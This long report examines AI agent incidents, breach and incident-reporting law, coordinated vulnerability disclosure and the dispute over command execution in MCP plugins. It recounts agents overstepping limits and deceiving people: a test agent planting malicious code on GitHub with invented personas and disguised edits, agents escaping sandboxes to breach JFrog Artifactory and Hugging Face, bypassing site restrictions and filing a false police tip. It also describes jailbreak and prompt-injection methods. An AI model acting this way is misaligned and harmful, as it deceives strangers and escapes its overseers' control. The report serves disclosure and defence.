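American states have their own breach laws, which are mostly narrower. California's, for instance, applies when someone acquires certain kinds of personal information without authorisation, so deletion alone would not usually trigger it. Since the start of 2026, a business there has had 30 days from discovering a breach to tell affected residents, with some exceptions. A company that holds data belonging to another business must tell that business about a breach immediately.

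These duties fall on whoever held the data. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out whether it was required to notify its own customers, even though OpenAI's agents had caused the breach.

| Duty | Model provider | Harness maker | Plugin author | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State "critical safety incident" laws | Yes, if it developed a frontier model | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for a model with systemic risk | No | No | No |
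| AI Act, Article 73, once the high-risk rules apply | Only if it also provides the high-risk system | Only if it provides the high-risk system | Rarely | Tells the provider and authorities; has the provider's duty too if it built the system |
| GDPR | Usually a processor, so it tells the deployer | Only if its service handles the data | Only if its service handles the data | Usually the controller, so it tells the authority and, at high risk, the people affected |
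| State breach laws | Tells the data's owner if its own copy is breached | Same, if it holds data | Same, if it holds data | Tells affected residents and sometimes the state |

The "only if" entries are important for open-source software because a harness or plugin that runs entirely on the deployer's computers may send nothing to its author. The author then has no data to protect and no way to learn of the breach.

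### Two voluntary disclosures

Because there are so few binding duties to disclose, most of what the public knows about agent incidents comes from organisations that chose to publish. Two disclosures from 2026 differ a lot in how much an outsider can check.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its *Incident Report* on August 4, 2026. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model providers' cybersecurity filters switched off. In ten of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

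In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity had started, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to tell the users it had contacted. In the report, AISI also acknowledged that some prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, that nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone, and that AISI had no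 monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI did not name the project or the outsider who had recognised the code as malicious. SC World later identified the project as myNetwork and the outsider as Sinan Can Demir, who had warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent tried to discredit Demir from a fake account. So a member of the public spotted the attack while the agent was still running, but had no way of knowing that it came from a British government test.

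Oddly, the American definition does not cover the deception in this incident, which is some of the clearest by an AI agent that anyone has documented. The state laws cover deception "against the frontier developer", which in this case was Anthropic, but the agent deceived strangers on GitHub. AISI, as the deployer, would have had no duty under those laws either.

Anthropic disclosed the behaviour on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts it into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White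 House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but without the names readers have to take the word "minimal" on trust. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

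One affected organisation, the Philadelphia police, identified itself. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip, which had never reached an investigator, filed as spam in the site's records.

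Most of the delay seems to have occurred because Anthropic had not noticed the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months after it happened. Anthropic then notified the police less than three weeks later. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the time after discovery. The tip did no harm only because it was marked as spam.

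AISI made the better disclosure. It said how many runs it had examined and what it had done wrong, and it published a week after the alert. Disclosure was also easier for AISI, because its job is to find alarming behaviour and it has no customers to lose. In October, Anthropic published its own analysis of the AISI incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent AISI report, so the model provider and the deployer have both given public accounts of that incident.

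### Should more incidents be reportable?

The events of the summer support wider reporting, because without Hugging Face's notice some of the victims might still not know about the break-ins. That notice prompted OpenAI to get in touch, and OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered the break-ins by Anthropic's models. The earliest of the incidents Anthropic reported in July dated from April, according to Lowenstein, a law firm that compared the disclosures.

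Arnold and Llerena would call for a report when the information is likely to change how the government or the public understands the risk. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and security failures would all count, even before anyone is harmed. They would also pay more attention to models that a company uses only internally, such as OpenAI's prototype. These tend to be more capable than the company's public models and may run with fewer safeguards.

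They add that voluntary reporting is unfair because a company that publishes details attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

The most obvious objection to a reporting duty is the workload. Anthropic's widest search flagged millions of transcripts for closer review, but only four serious incidents emerged. A loosely worded duty could send a small state office more trivial reports than it can handle. Arnold and Llerena propose a brief initial notice with a fuller account after the emergency, and periodic reports for less urgent events. They would also let regulators adjust the list of reportable events as some kinds become familiar. This seems workable, but it requires an agency with enough expertise to know which events to drop from the list.

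Companies also worry that a detailed report may reveal trade secrets, or a flaw that the affected organisation has not yet fixed. Arnold and Llerena agree that clear protections are needed but warn against taking them too far, because some state laws restrict what agencies can pass on about a company's internal use of its models. A report about a national-security risk is of limited use if the state agency that receives it cannot share it.

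The strongest objection to a reporting duty is that it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the duty begins at discovery, a company can avoid it by reviewing fewer transcripts. Anthropic could have stopped after its first search, and nobody outside the company would have known about the fourth incident. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that companies can't escape the duty by staying ignorant, and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports.

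Anonymised totals would help a regulator see trends but would not help the Philadelphia police. It would make sense to separate notice to regulators from notice to the organisations affected. A regulator can often wait for a quarterly summary, but an organisation that an agent has broken into needs to know promptly which of its systems the agent reached. The state incident laws provide for notice only to the authorities, which is a bigger gap than their narrow definition of an incident.

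### Who must tell the accounting firm's client?

If the accounting firm is in the EU, its agent's deletion of the client's personal files is probably a personal-data breach, and the firm is the controller. The firm must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss, unless the loss is unlikely to put the client's rights at risk, for example because the firm restored everything from a backup within an hour. If the files are permanently lost and the client needed them, say for a tax dispute, the firm must probably tell the client too. In an American state whose law covers only the acquisition of data, the firm may have no statutory duty to notify anyone of the deletion.

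Breach laws concern data, so any duty to tell the client about the stolen money would come from the firm's contract or professional obligations.

The model provider almost certainly has nothing to report under the state laws. The $100,000 loss is far below the $1 billion threshold, nobody was injured, and the model followed a stranger's instruction without deceiving its developer. Article 55 is less clear, because losing that much might count as serious harm to property for a private individual, but the provider can't report an incident it hasn't heard of. Article 73 would not apply even after 2027, since paying invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses.

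These laws do not require the harness maker or the plugin's maintainer to tell the client anything if their software ran on the firm's own machines. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product-security law, may require a commercial manufacturer to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but only once it knows about the flaw. The firm is most likely to know, but none of the incident or breach laws requires it to tell the plugin's maintainer, whose other users are still opening invoices with the same code.

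## How is a flaw disclosed when several suppliers share it?

People who find flaws like the one in the accounting firm's invoice plugin normally follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time. Researchers and software companies developed this convention for ordinary bugs, which usually have one owner and a definite fix. But when an agent combines several suppliers' software, a dozen products may include the same faulty code, or the flaw may be a tendency in the model's behavior that nobody can patch in the usual sense.

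### From private report to publication

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) explains how a supplier should receive reports of flaws and publish advisories about them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports since 1988, published a fuller guide in 2017. Together, the two documents set out roughly this sequence.

1. A finder discovers the flaw. The finder may be a researcher, a customer or a company investigating an incident.
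2. The finder reports it privately to the supplier, with enough detail to reproduce it.
3. The supplier triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and working out which versions have it.
4. The supplier writes and tests a fix.
5. Until an agreed date, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. This period is the embargo.
6. The supplier publishes an advisory that lists the affected and fixed versions, usually with a CVE number, a public identifier that lets users and scanning tools recognise the flaw.
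7. Users install the fix.

People argue mostly about the embargo, the period during which a flaw is kept secret. Publishing early helps attackers, but a supplier with no deadline may leave its customers exposed for years without telling them. As a compromise, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the supplier, whether or not a fix exists, though it may publish earlier or later in some cases.

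### When several suppliers share the secret

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, has published guidelines for disclosing flaws that affect more than one supplier. Under these guidelines, the finder, the supplier whose code contains the flaw, or a neutral body such as CERT/CC can coordinate the disclosure. A neutral coordinator is most useful when the finder can't identify all the affected companies or when those companies are competitors.

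The upstream supplier usually needs to know first because it has to write the fix. Downstream suppliers need to know before publication so that they can build the fix into their own products. But telling more people increases the risk of a leak, and anyone who isn't told learns of the flaw when it is published, at the same time as attackers.

FIRST advises participants to plan for a leak. Whoever notices one should alert the others immediately, and the group should then publish whatever fixes and advice it has ready. A leak forced early publication of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors that Google reported to chip makers in June 2017. The companies had agreed to publish on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and guessed the reason. The companies published on January 3, before some of the fixes were ready.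 Intel had told selected customers in advance but not the US government's computer emergency team.

As with Linux, the maintainers of open-source harnesses and plugins often write fixes in public, so a fix can reveal the flaw before any downstream product has included the fix.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. If the supplier ships a fix in that time, the team publishes them 30 days after the fix. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

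In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial to address what it called the upstream patch gap, the period when an upstream supplier has a fix but users of downstream products haven't yet received it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces which supplier received the report, which product it concerns, when it was sent and when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires, but does not describe the flaw.

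A harness maker that sees such a notice about one of its components can ask the supplier about the coming fix and reserve time to ship it. But the notice doesn't put the supplier and harness maker in contact, and a harness maker that doesn't know it has inherited the component will ignore the notice. Project Zero acknowledged that the notices could bring unwelcome attention to suppliers with no downstream products, where the early warning helps nobody.

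### Which product gets the CVE number

Organisations approved by the CVE Program assign CVE numbers to flaws. An approved supplier normally gets the first chance to number flaws in its own products. JFrog, for example, assigns the numbers for Artifactory, the package service that OpenAI's agents broke through in July 2026. This is efficient because the supplier knows its code best, but it also lets the supplier write the public description of its own mistake.

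A flaw in shared code, such as an open-source library, gets one identifying number, and every product that contains the code refers to that number. If the same mistake appears in code written separately for different programs, each program gets its own number. A flaw in a shared standard gets a single number only if no product can follow the standard without being vulnerable.

JFrog's release notes for November 2 include both patterns. One HTTP/2 flaw has a single number, while another problem has separate numbers for the programming languages Go, Python and Java. None of these flaws began in JFrog's code. Artifactory inherited them from components it uses.

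A product can contain a faulty component without being vulnerable. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* lists upstream flaws that the company believes do not affect Artifactory, with reasons. JFrog dismisses one critical flaw on the grounds that Artifactory never uses the affected algorithm. Such a statement saves customers a lot of needless work if it is correct, but they have little means of checking it.

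The CVE rules do not exclude a flaw merely because it involves AI. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a user's data with a crafted email, although Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. But a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, give dangerous advice or invent facts usually gets no CVE number. A CVE record identifies a product, the affected versions and a breach of security, and a tendency is hard to describe in those terms.

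Many plugin problems also never get a CVE number. A company may have written the plugin for its own use, or someone may misuse a dangerous permission that the plugin openly has. A plugin written to steal data is malware, which registries and security groups track on separate lists. A scanner that checks only CVE numbers will miss all of these.

### When did JFrog learn of each flaw?

OpenAI's agents exploited at least four flaws in Artifactory between May and July 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the release notes for customers who run the software on their own machines.

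| Flaw | First known use by the agents | Report to JFrog | Public fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory could fetch outside addresses for an agent that had no internet access | May 26 | No public date | Unclear which fix applies |
| Refreshing a login token could turn an ordinary user into an administrator | June 26 | July 6 | July 15 |
| The image cache could store an attacker's file under a trusted name | July 9 | No public date | August 12 |
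| Ruby package handling could run an attacker's code | July 13 | No public date | July 27 |

The CVE numbers in the second and fourth rows are inferred from matching descriptions. JFrog's advisory for CVE-2026-65616 describes a token flaw just like the one OpenAI reported on July 6, and CVE-2026-65617 fits the Ruby flaw, but neither company appears to have confirmed either match. OpenAI gave the number of the cache flaw, CVE-2026-66384.

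JFrog fixed the token flaw nine days after hearing of it, well within a 90-day or even a 45-day deadline. The fix would have missed Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws under attack by two days, though it is debatable whether that limit covers agents attacking their own developer's server.

OpenAI may have been slower with the flaw in the first row, even though its staff noticed agents on the internet in May. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praised OpenAI for disclosing the flaws "responsibly and immediately". This is fair for the token flaw, which OpenAI reported a day after its responders found the compromised server, but there is no public evidence that it applies to the one from May. OpenAI's policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software, published in June 2025, sets no default deadline for publication.

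On July 27 JFrog released fixes for nine flaws with CVE numbers. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) counts eight that JFrog credited to OpenAI staff. MITRE's official record for one of the nine, *CVE-2026-65922* (2026), credits a researcher at the security company Oligo, so the release is not necessarily a list of the flaws the agents exploited.

JFrog also published four other records that day for flaws it had already fixed. One was the token flaw. The other three affected only versions older than its May 26 release, so customers who had kept up to date were already safe from them. One of these three, CVE-2026-65618, lists OpenAI researchers as the reporters, according to *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models*. Like the flaw from May, it involves unauthorised requests to other addresses. JFrog hasn't disclosed which version OpenAI was running,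 so the agents may have first reached the internet through a flaw that already had a fix.

JFrog wrote on July 27 that it had released a fix for all its customers, but the fix for the cache flaw came 16 days later. That flaw played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and JFrog may not have known about it by July 27. However, JFrog did wait until the August fixes to publish at least one other flaw that OpenAI had found. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) shows that JFrog had reserved a CVE number for this minor flaw, credited to an OpenAI researcher, on July 23.

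### Did any customer have a fix early?

JFrog updates its cloud servers itself, so customers who used its cloud service had their fixes by July 27 without doing anything. JFrog did not say when it installed them. From July 15, customers who hosted Artifactory themselves could install the token fix, but only in the 7.146 series. JFrog's advisory lists no fixed version in any older series, so customers on those had to make a larger upgrade.

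It is harder to tell when OpenAI was fully patched. JFrog wrote on August 5 that OpenAI had been running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event", but did not say which event it meant.

If the "fully patched" claim refers to the compromise that OpenAI's responders found on July 5, OpenAI was protected more than a week before the public fix. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw by July 6. But OpenAI's technical report describes a workaround in which staff rebuilt the server, removed a shared login and blocked the vulnerable addresses, rather than installing a new version from JFrog. The agents also got through the server again on July 8, which suggests that it was not fully patched.

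JFrog may instead have meant the alert of July 19. OpenAI added protections against the Ruby flaw on July 20 and worked with JFrog to test its patches, so OpenAI may have had working fixes up to a week before other self-hosted customers.

On either reading, OpenAI had some protection first. This was not improper, since a finder always knows before anyone else and JFrog needed someone to test the fixes. But OpenAI was also a customer, and the other customers did not know they were waiting for fixes. They could have learned by about July 13 that JFrog had received a report about Artifactory from a notice like those Project Zero now publishes.

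### What the release notes left out

JFrog's notes for July 27 do not mention that anyone had exploited the flaws. In a blog post the same day, JFrog acknowledged that OpenAI's models had used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, but did not say which flaws. *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models* listed what customers still didn't know, including how many flaws the models had used and what access an attacker would need. JFrog declined a reporter's request for such details.

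These omissions matter because companies have far more updates than they have time to install, and evidence of real attacks is one of the best reasons to install one first. The notes did include a warning that several flaws could combine into a critical attack "if Anonymous Access is enabled", but they also stated that this setting is off by default. A customer with the default setting could easily have concluded that the update wasn't urgent, even though OpenAI's agents had used an ordinary shared login, not anonymous access, when they made themselves administrators.

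The omission spread to other databases. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026), a public page that combines data about the token flaw, listed its exploitation status as "none" and its estimated chance of exploitation as under 1%. On August 4 the page still said no fix was available, three weeks after JFrog had released one. According to OpenCVE, JFrog reserved the CVE number on July 22, so the company must have added it to its July 15 notes later. For at least a week, anyone could compare the old and new versions to look for the flaw, while scanners had no number to search for.

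JFrog argues that speed of repair matters most, because AI models now find flaws so quickly that a supplier who waits for weeks helps attackers. It also says that it told its self-hosted customers to upgrade. Withholding details can give those customers time to do so, and JFrog did act quickly on the one report whose date is public.

The critics are still right that customers should have been told someone had exploited a flaw. This would have helped them decide what to do that evening and given attackers almost no technical help, especially as OpenAI had announced the escape six days earlier.

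Artifactory's later flaws show how little time they may have. JFrog disclosed a critical one, CVE-2026-82329, on August 28. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under attack on September 2, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Smith's *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting three Artifactory flaws in mid-September and that customers were slow to install the fixes.

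JFrog has since disclosed less about its flaws. Its releases of October 26 fixed several serious flaws without giving their identification numbers, which it promised to share after a "disclosure review", and it has moved its detailed release notes behind a customer login. This keeps descriptions of the flaws from casual attackers, but a capable attacker who obtains the update can still look for the flaws by comparing it with the previous version, and AI models have made this much easier.

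### Flaws with no patch

JFrog could reproduce the token flaw, correct the code and ship a new version, but a supplier often cannot take any of these steps when a model misbehaves.

Many failures appear only sometimes. If a model obeys a hidden instruction in 5% of attempts, someone at the provider would have to try the reported example 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A repair is also hard to confirm, because a model that passes 100 tests in a row might still fail about 3% of the time. A useful report therefore has to include the number of attempts, the number of failures, the exact model version and the settings.

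The same flaw can occur in competitors' models. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used openly available models to generate strings of text that overcame a model's refusals, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked on OpenAI's models in up to 84% of cases and on Anthropic's Claude in about 2%. Someone who finds the flaw in one model can't tell from that model which other providers to warn, so an embargo may have to include a whole industry. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a single notice about two ways to bypass safeguards on several companies' chatbots.

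Those disclosing a flaw may also have no repair to wait for. Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that an odd request could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, which gave OpenAI time to block the request. But they pointed out that blocking a particular request doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the model has memorised the text. Even blocking is difficult with a downloadable model, because the developer can't change the copies people already have.

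This weakens the case for long embargoes on AI flaws. Keeping a flaw secret makes sense while a fix is being prepared, but if no fix is expected, deployers may be better off knowing early so they can restrict what their agents are allowed to do. The exception is a flaw that helps people do something very dangerous and that deployers can't guard against, because publishing the method mainly helps those who would misuse it.

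### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for AI flaw reports and rules of conduct for the people who test models. It asks providers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including safety problems that are not security bugs, and to promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. It also calls for a coordination centre that would pass each report to every provider, deployer and authority it might concern.

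The centre is the most useful of these ideas for agents, because someone who finds a flaw but sees only the deployer's side often can't tell which supplier's part has failed. It is also the hardest to build. Somebody has to pay for it and sort good reports from bad ones, and attackers would want its files, which would describe unrepaired flaws in many companies' models.

Most of what companies have built since is narrower. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both ran programmes that paid up to $25,000 for a general method of defeating their safeguards against helping with biological or similar weapons. Each programme covered one kind of flaw in one company's models, and OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, offered a standard legal promise to protect good-faith AI research, which its customers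 can choose to adopt. *FLARE-AI*, the 2026 proposal for reporting AI flaws, is broader. For a flaw that several providers share, CERT/CC is still the closest thing to the centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

### Whom should the accounting firm tell?

The accounting firm is the finder, although it did not set out to look for flaws. It should send roughly these notices.

| Recipient | When | What the recipient can do |
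|---|---|---|
| Harness maker | At once, privately | Remove or replace the plugin it ships, and turn on approval for payments |
| Plugin's maintainer | At once, privately, unless the mislabelling looks deliberate | Correct the code and release a new version |
| Registry operator | At once if it looks deliberate, otherwise if the maintainer doesn't reply | Block downloads of the faulty version |
| Model provider | At once, privately | Test the invoice on its models and filter similar instructions |
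| CERT/CC or a national equivalent | When other harnesses may include the plugin, or a supplier doesn't reply | Find and contact the other suppliers |
| Other users of the plugin | Within about a week | Switch the plugin off or require approval for every payment |

Notifying the plugin's maintainer may be risky because the plugin changed hands before the theft, and a new maintainer who planted the flaw would use a private report to hide the evidence. The firm can't easily tell whether the flaw was deliberate, so it should at least give the harness maker the same report on the same day.

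Waiting 90 days to disclose the flaw is much too long because a fraudster has already used it. Seven days is more reasonable, even if there is no new version by then, because other businesses can protect themselves by switching the plugin off. The firm should remove its client's details from the invoice and the logs before sending them to anyone.

The mislabelling in the plugin's code should get one CVE number, and the harness maker should refer to that number in its own advisory. The missing approval step could get another if the harness maker accepts that it was a flaw rather than a setting. The model's susceptibility to the hidden instruction will probably get none, so a business that uses the same model with a different plugin to open invoices may receive no warning.

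## Who has to repair a flaw that many products inherit?

When the accounting firm reports the mislabelled invoice, each supplier can reply that the repair is somebody else's job. The harness maker can point out that it didn't write the plugin, and the plugin's maintainer can argue that a good model would have ignored the hidden instruction. In 2026 the suppliers of at least 13 products gave answers like these about one function in the software that connects agents to plugins.

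### How the Model Context Protocol starts a plugin

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. In MCP, a plugin is called a "server", even if it runs on the user's own laptop. Most developers use one of the official software development kits (SDKs), which are free libraries for various programming languages, instead of implementing the standard themselves.

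An SDK starts a local plugin like this.

1. A settings file or a form contains the command that launches the plugin.
2. The harness passes that command to the SDK.
3. The SDK hands the command to the operating system, which runs it.
4. If the command launched a plugin, the SDK connects to it through "stdio" (standard input and output, an ordinary channel for passing text between programs on one machine). If it launched something else, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

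Anyone who can choose the command can therefore run any program on that machine, with whatever access the harness has. Nobody in the dispute denies this, but they disagree about whether it is a flaw and, if so, whose flaw it is.

### What OX Security reported

*Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published by the software security company OX Security on April 15, 2026, describes a critical vulnerability that every developer who builds on the SDKs inherits. OX Security started its research in November 2025 and contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026. Its researchers went through more than 30 disclosure processes, which produced at least ten CVE numbers, and ran their own commands on six live platforms.

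The figure of 150 million downloads does not show how many products are exposed to this attack. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a rival security tool, it combines 73 million downloads of the Python SDK with 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, two packages from other suppliers that build on MCP. Some installations are probably counted twice, because installing FastMCP normally installs the SDK as well. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* adds that automated systems inflate download counts. A product that only launches commands its own developer wrote is also not exposed.

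OX found about 7,000 publicly reachable servers and extrapolated to 200,000 in total. The researchers got into the six live platforms, which is better evidence than either number.

### Thirteen refusals

Anthropic told OX that running the command was an explicit part of how stdio plugins work, and that "this design does represent a secure default". This reply is public only because OX quoted it. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reported that Anthropic had issued no statement of its own. Nine days after OX first contacted it, Anthropic changed its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters but left the code unchanged, and the researchers said the new wording "didn't fix anything".

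OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 13 products whose suppliers dismissed its reports, calling the behaviour expected. Some suppliers replied that their product exists to let users run code. Others described their code as a transport layer and left security to the developers who use it, as LangChain did. A few pointed out that the command runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps it away from other users' data. OX accepted this but noted that an attacker could still steal computing power.

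Google's reply about its coding harness, Gemini-CLI, differed slightly in that it acknowledged the problem, calling it a "known issue" with no fix planned soon.

Anthropic appears on the list twice, because it maintains the SDK and also makes a harness, Claude Code. It left the checking to harness makers in the first role and to users in the second. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVE numbers for their coding tools on the grounds that a user must approve any change to the settings file. OX objects that users may approve the change without knowing what it contains, which would leave the responsibility with the person who knows least.

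### Which products got a repair?

The downstream repairs were uneven. The table gives the position in April and May 2026, based mainly on OX's advisory and VentureBeat's survey.

| Product | How an outsider could choose the command | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Anyone with a valid key could add a plugin | Fixed; only administrators can now add one |
| Bisheng | Anyone could register an account and add a plugin | Fixed |
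| DocsGPT | The web page hid the option, but the server still accepted it | Fixed, at least on the hosted service |
| Letta | The web page hid the option, but the server still accepted it | Fixed on the hosted service; OX listed all versions as affected |
| LangFlow | The server gave a login token to anyone who asked | Partial at best |
| Flowise | A filter allowed programs that could launch other programs | VentureBeat lists a fix but advises against relying on the filter |
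| Upsonic | A filter allowed programs that could launch other programs | A warning to users |
| Windsurf | The agent could change the settings file without asking | Accounts conflict |

OX Security marked several other projects, including GPT Researcher and Agent Zero, only as "reported". According to its *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, LangFlow's maintainers took more than nine weeks to acknowledge the report directly, even though IBM owns the project.

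The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* counted DocsGPT among the unrepaired products, while OX's summary marked it as patched. Both could be right, because OX's advisory says DocsGPT had repaired its own website but the latest downloadable version was still vulnerable.

It is less clear whether Windsurf, a coding harness, has been fixed. It was the only coding tool OX tested where the attack needed no approval from the user. PolicyLayer says the vendor patched the flaw after version 1.9544.26, but gives no release note or fixed version number. OX and Tom's Hardware listed the flaw only as reported, and VentureBeat could not confirm a fix as of May 1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in version 1.9544.26. That may be just the version the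 researchers tested, and PolicyLayer may have taken it for the last vulnerable one. A business using Windsurf shouldn't assume a newer version is safe without confirmation from the vendor.

### Who could have changed the SDK?

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. OX wrote to Anthropic about a month later, and Anthropic answered. Tom's Hardware reported in April that the Linux Foundation governed the protocol but Anthropic still maintained the reference SDKs.

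So the foundation was formally in charge of the project, while Anthropic controlled the code in question. One of OX's proposals was a setting that developers would have to switch on before the SDK would run arbitrary commands. Since that would change a function in the SDK but not the messages that MCP programs exchange, the SDK's maintainers could probably have added it without revising the standard, so the donation doesn't explain the refusal.

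The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now sets out a procedure for shared flaws. Maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether the others have the same problem, so that they can publish fixes together. If the cause lies in the specification, they raise it with the specification's maintainers. But the policy lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities, and warns that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". The example in the policy's summary concerns a harness and a plugin that attack each other. OX's case differs because an outsider chooses what the harness launches.

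The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" and places most of the work on harness makers. A harness that offers one-click installation of local plugins must show the user the exact command, warn that it could be dangerous and get explicit approval. It should also run the plugin in a sandbox. These rules are sensible, but the mandatory ones apply to one-click installation, and their wording doesn't clearly cover what happened in Windsurf, where the agent rewrote the settings file itself.

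### Would one upstream change have protected everyone?

OX argues that a change to the SDKs would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users". That would have depended on which of OX's proposals Anthropic adopted.

One proposal was to let users choose only from complete commands that a developer had written in advance. This would have blocked most of the attacks in the table, but it would also have stopped users from adding plugins unknown to the developer. Adding such plugins is a large part of the purpose of some of these products, so their makers would presumably have bypassed the SDK.

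Another was a list of permitted programs. Flowise already had one, and OX got past it in one step. OX presents this as proof that downstream filtering fails, but the same kind of list would have failed in the SDK.

The opt-in setting is the most practical of the three. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the protocol could block arbitrary commands unless a developer set a flag whose name warned of the danger. A product like LangFlow would have set the flag and remained vulnerable, but its developers would have had to read the warning first, and a scanner could have found every product that used the flag.

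Anthropic's side also has a good argument. As VentureBeat describes it, stdio exists to launch local programs, so anyone who can edit the settings already has authority to run commands on that machine. If the SDK restricted what it launched, an attacker could put the harmful code inside the plugin instead. Patch Day Alert reports that ARMO, another security company, has argued that using stdio is no more dangerous than installing a software package. That comparison works when the owner of a laptop picks a plugin, but not when a stranger picks one for LangFlow's server.

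Unlike the SDK, the product that calls it can distinguish those two situations. For example, LiteLLM named Anthropic's SDK in the title of its security notice, but it fixed the problem by requiring an administrator's role, which an SDK can't check because it has no information about who LiteLLM's administrators are. Every product in the table also had its own mistake or risky design choice about who could supply a command. Describing the affair as a single flaw with 150 million copies is therefore misleading.

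Still, callers can know best only if they know that what they are using is dangerous. OX's advisory lists an earlier vulnerability with the same root cause, CVE-2025-49596, in MCP Inspector, the protocol project's own debugging tool. Since the people who designed stdio exposed it by accident, it was optimistic to expect hundreds of other teams to avoid the same mistake.

Documentation doesn't settle whether something is a flaw, either. Railway's interface was working as designed when an agent erased PocketOS's data, but Railway still added a delay for everyone instead of telling each customer to build one. Anthropic could have done something similar with the opt-in flag. Its objection about moving the attack elsewhere is weak here because the flag would leave the function intact, and a warning period would have given existing products time to adapt.

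A fair division would make the SDK's maintainers responsible for safe defaults and prominent warnings, and product makers responsible for controlling who can choose a command. Product makers also can't wait for an upstream change that may never come, so LiteLLM was right to patch first, regardless of who was to blame.

### Prompt injection has no complete repair

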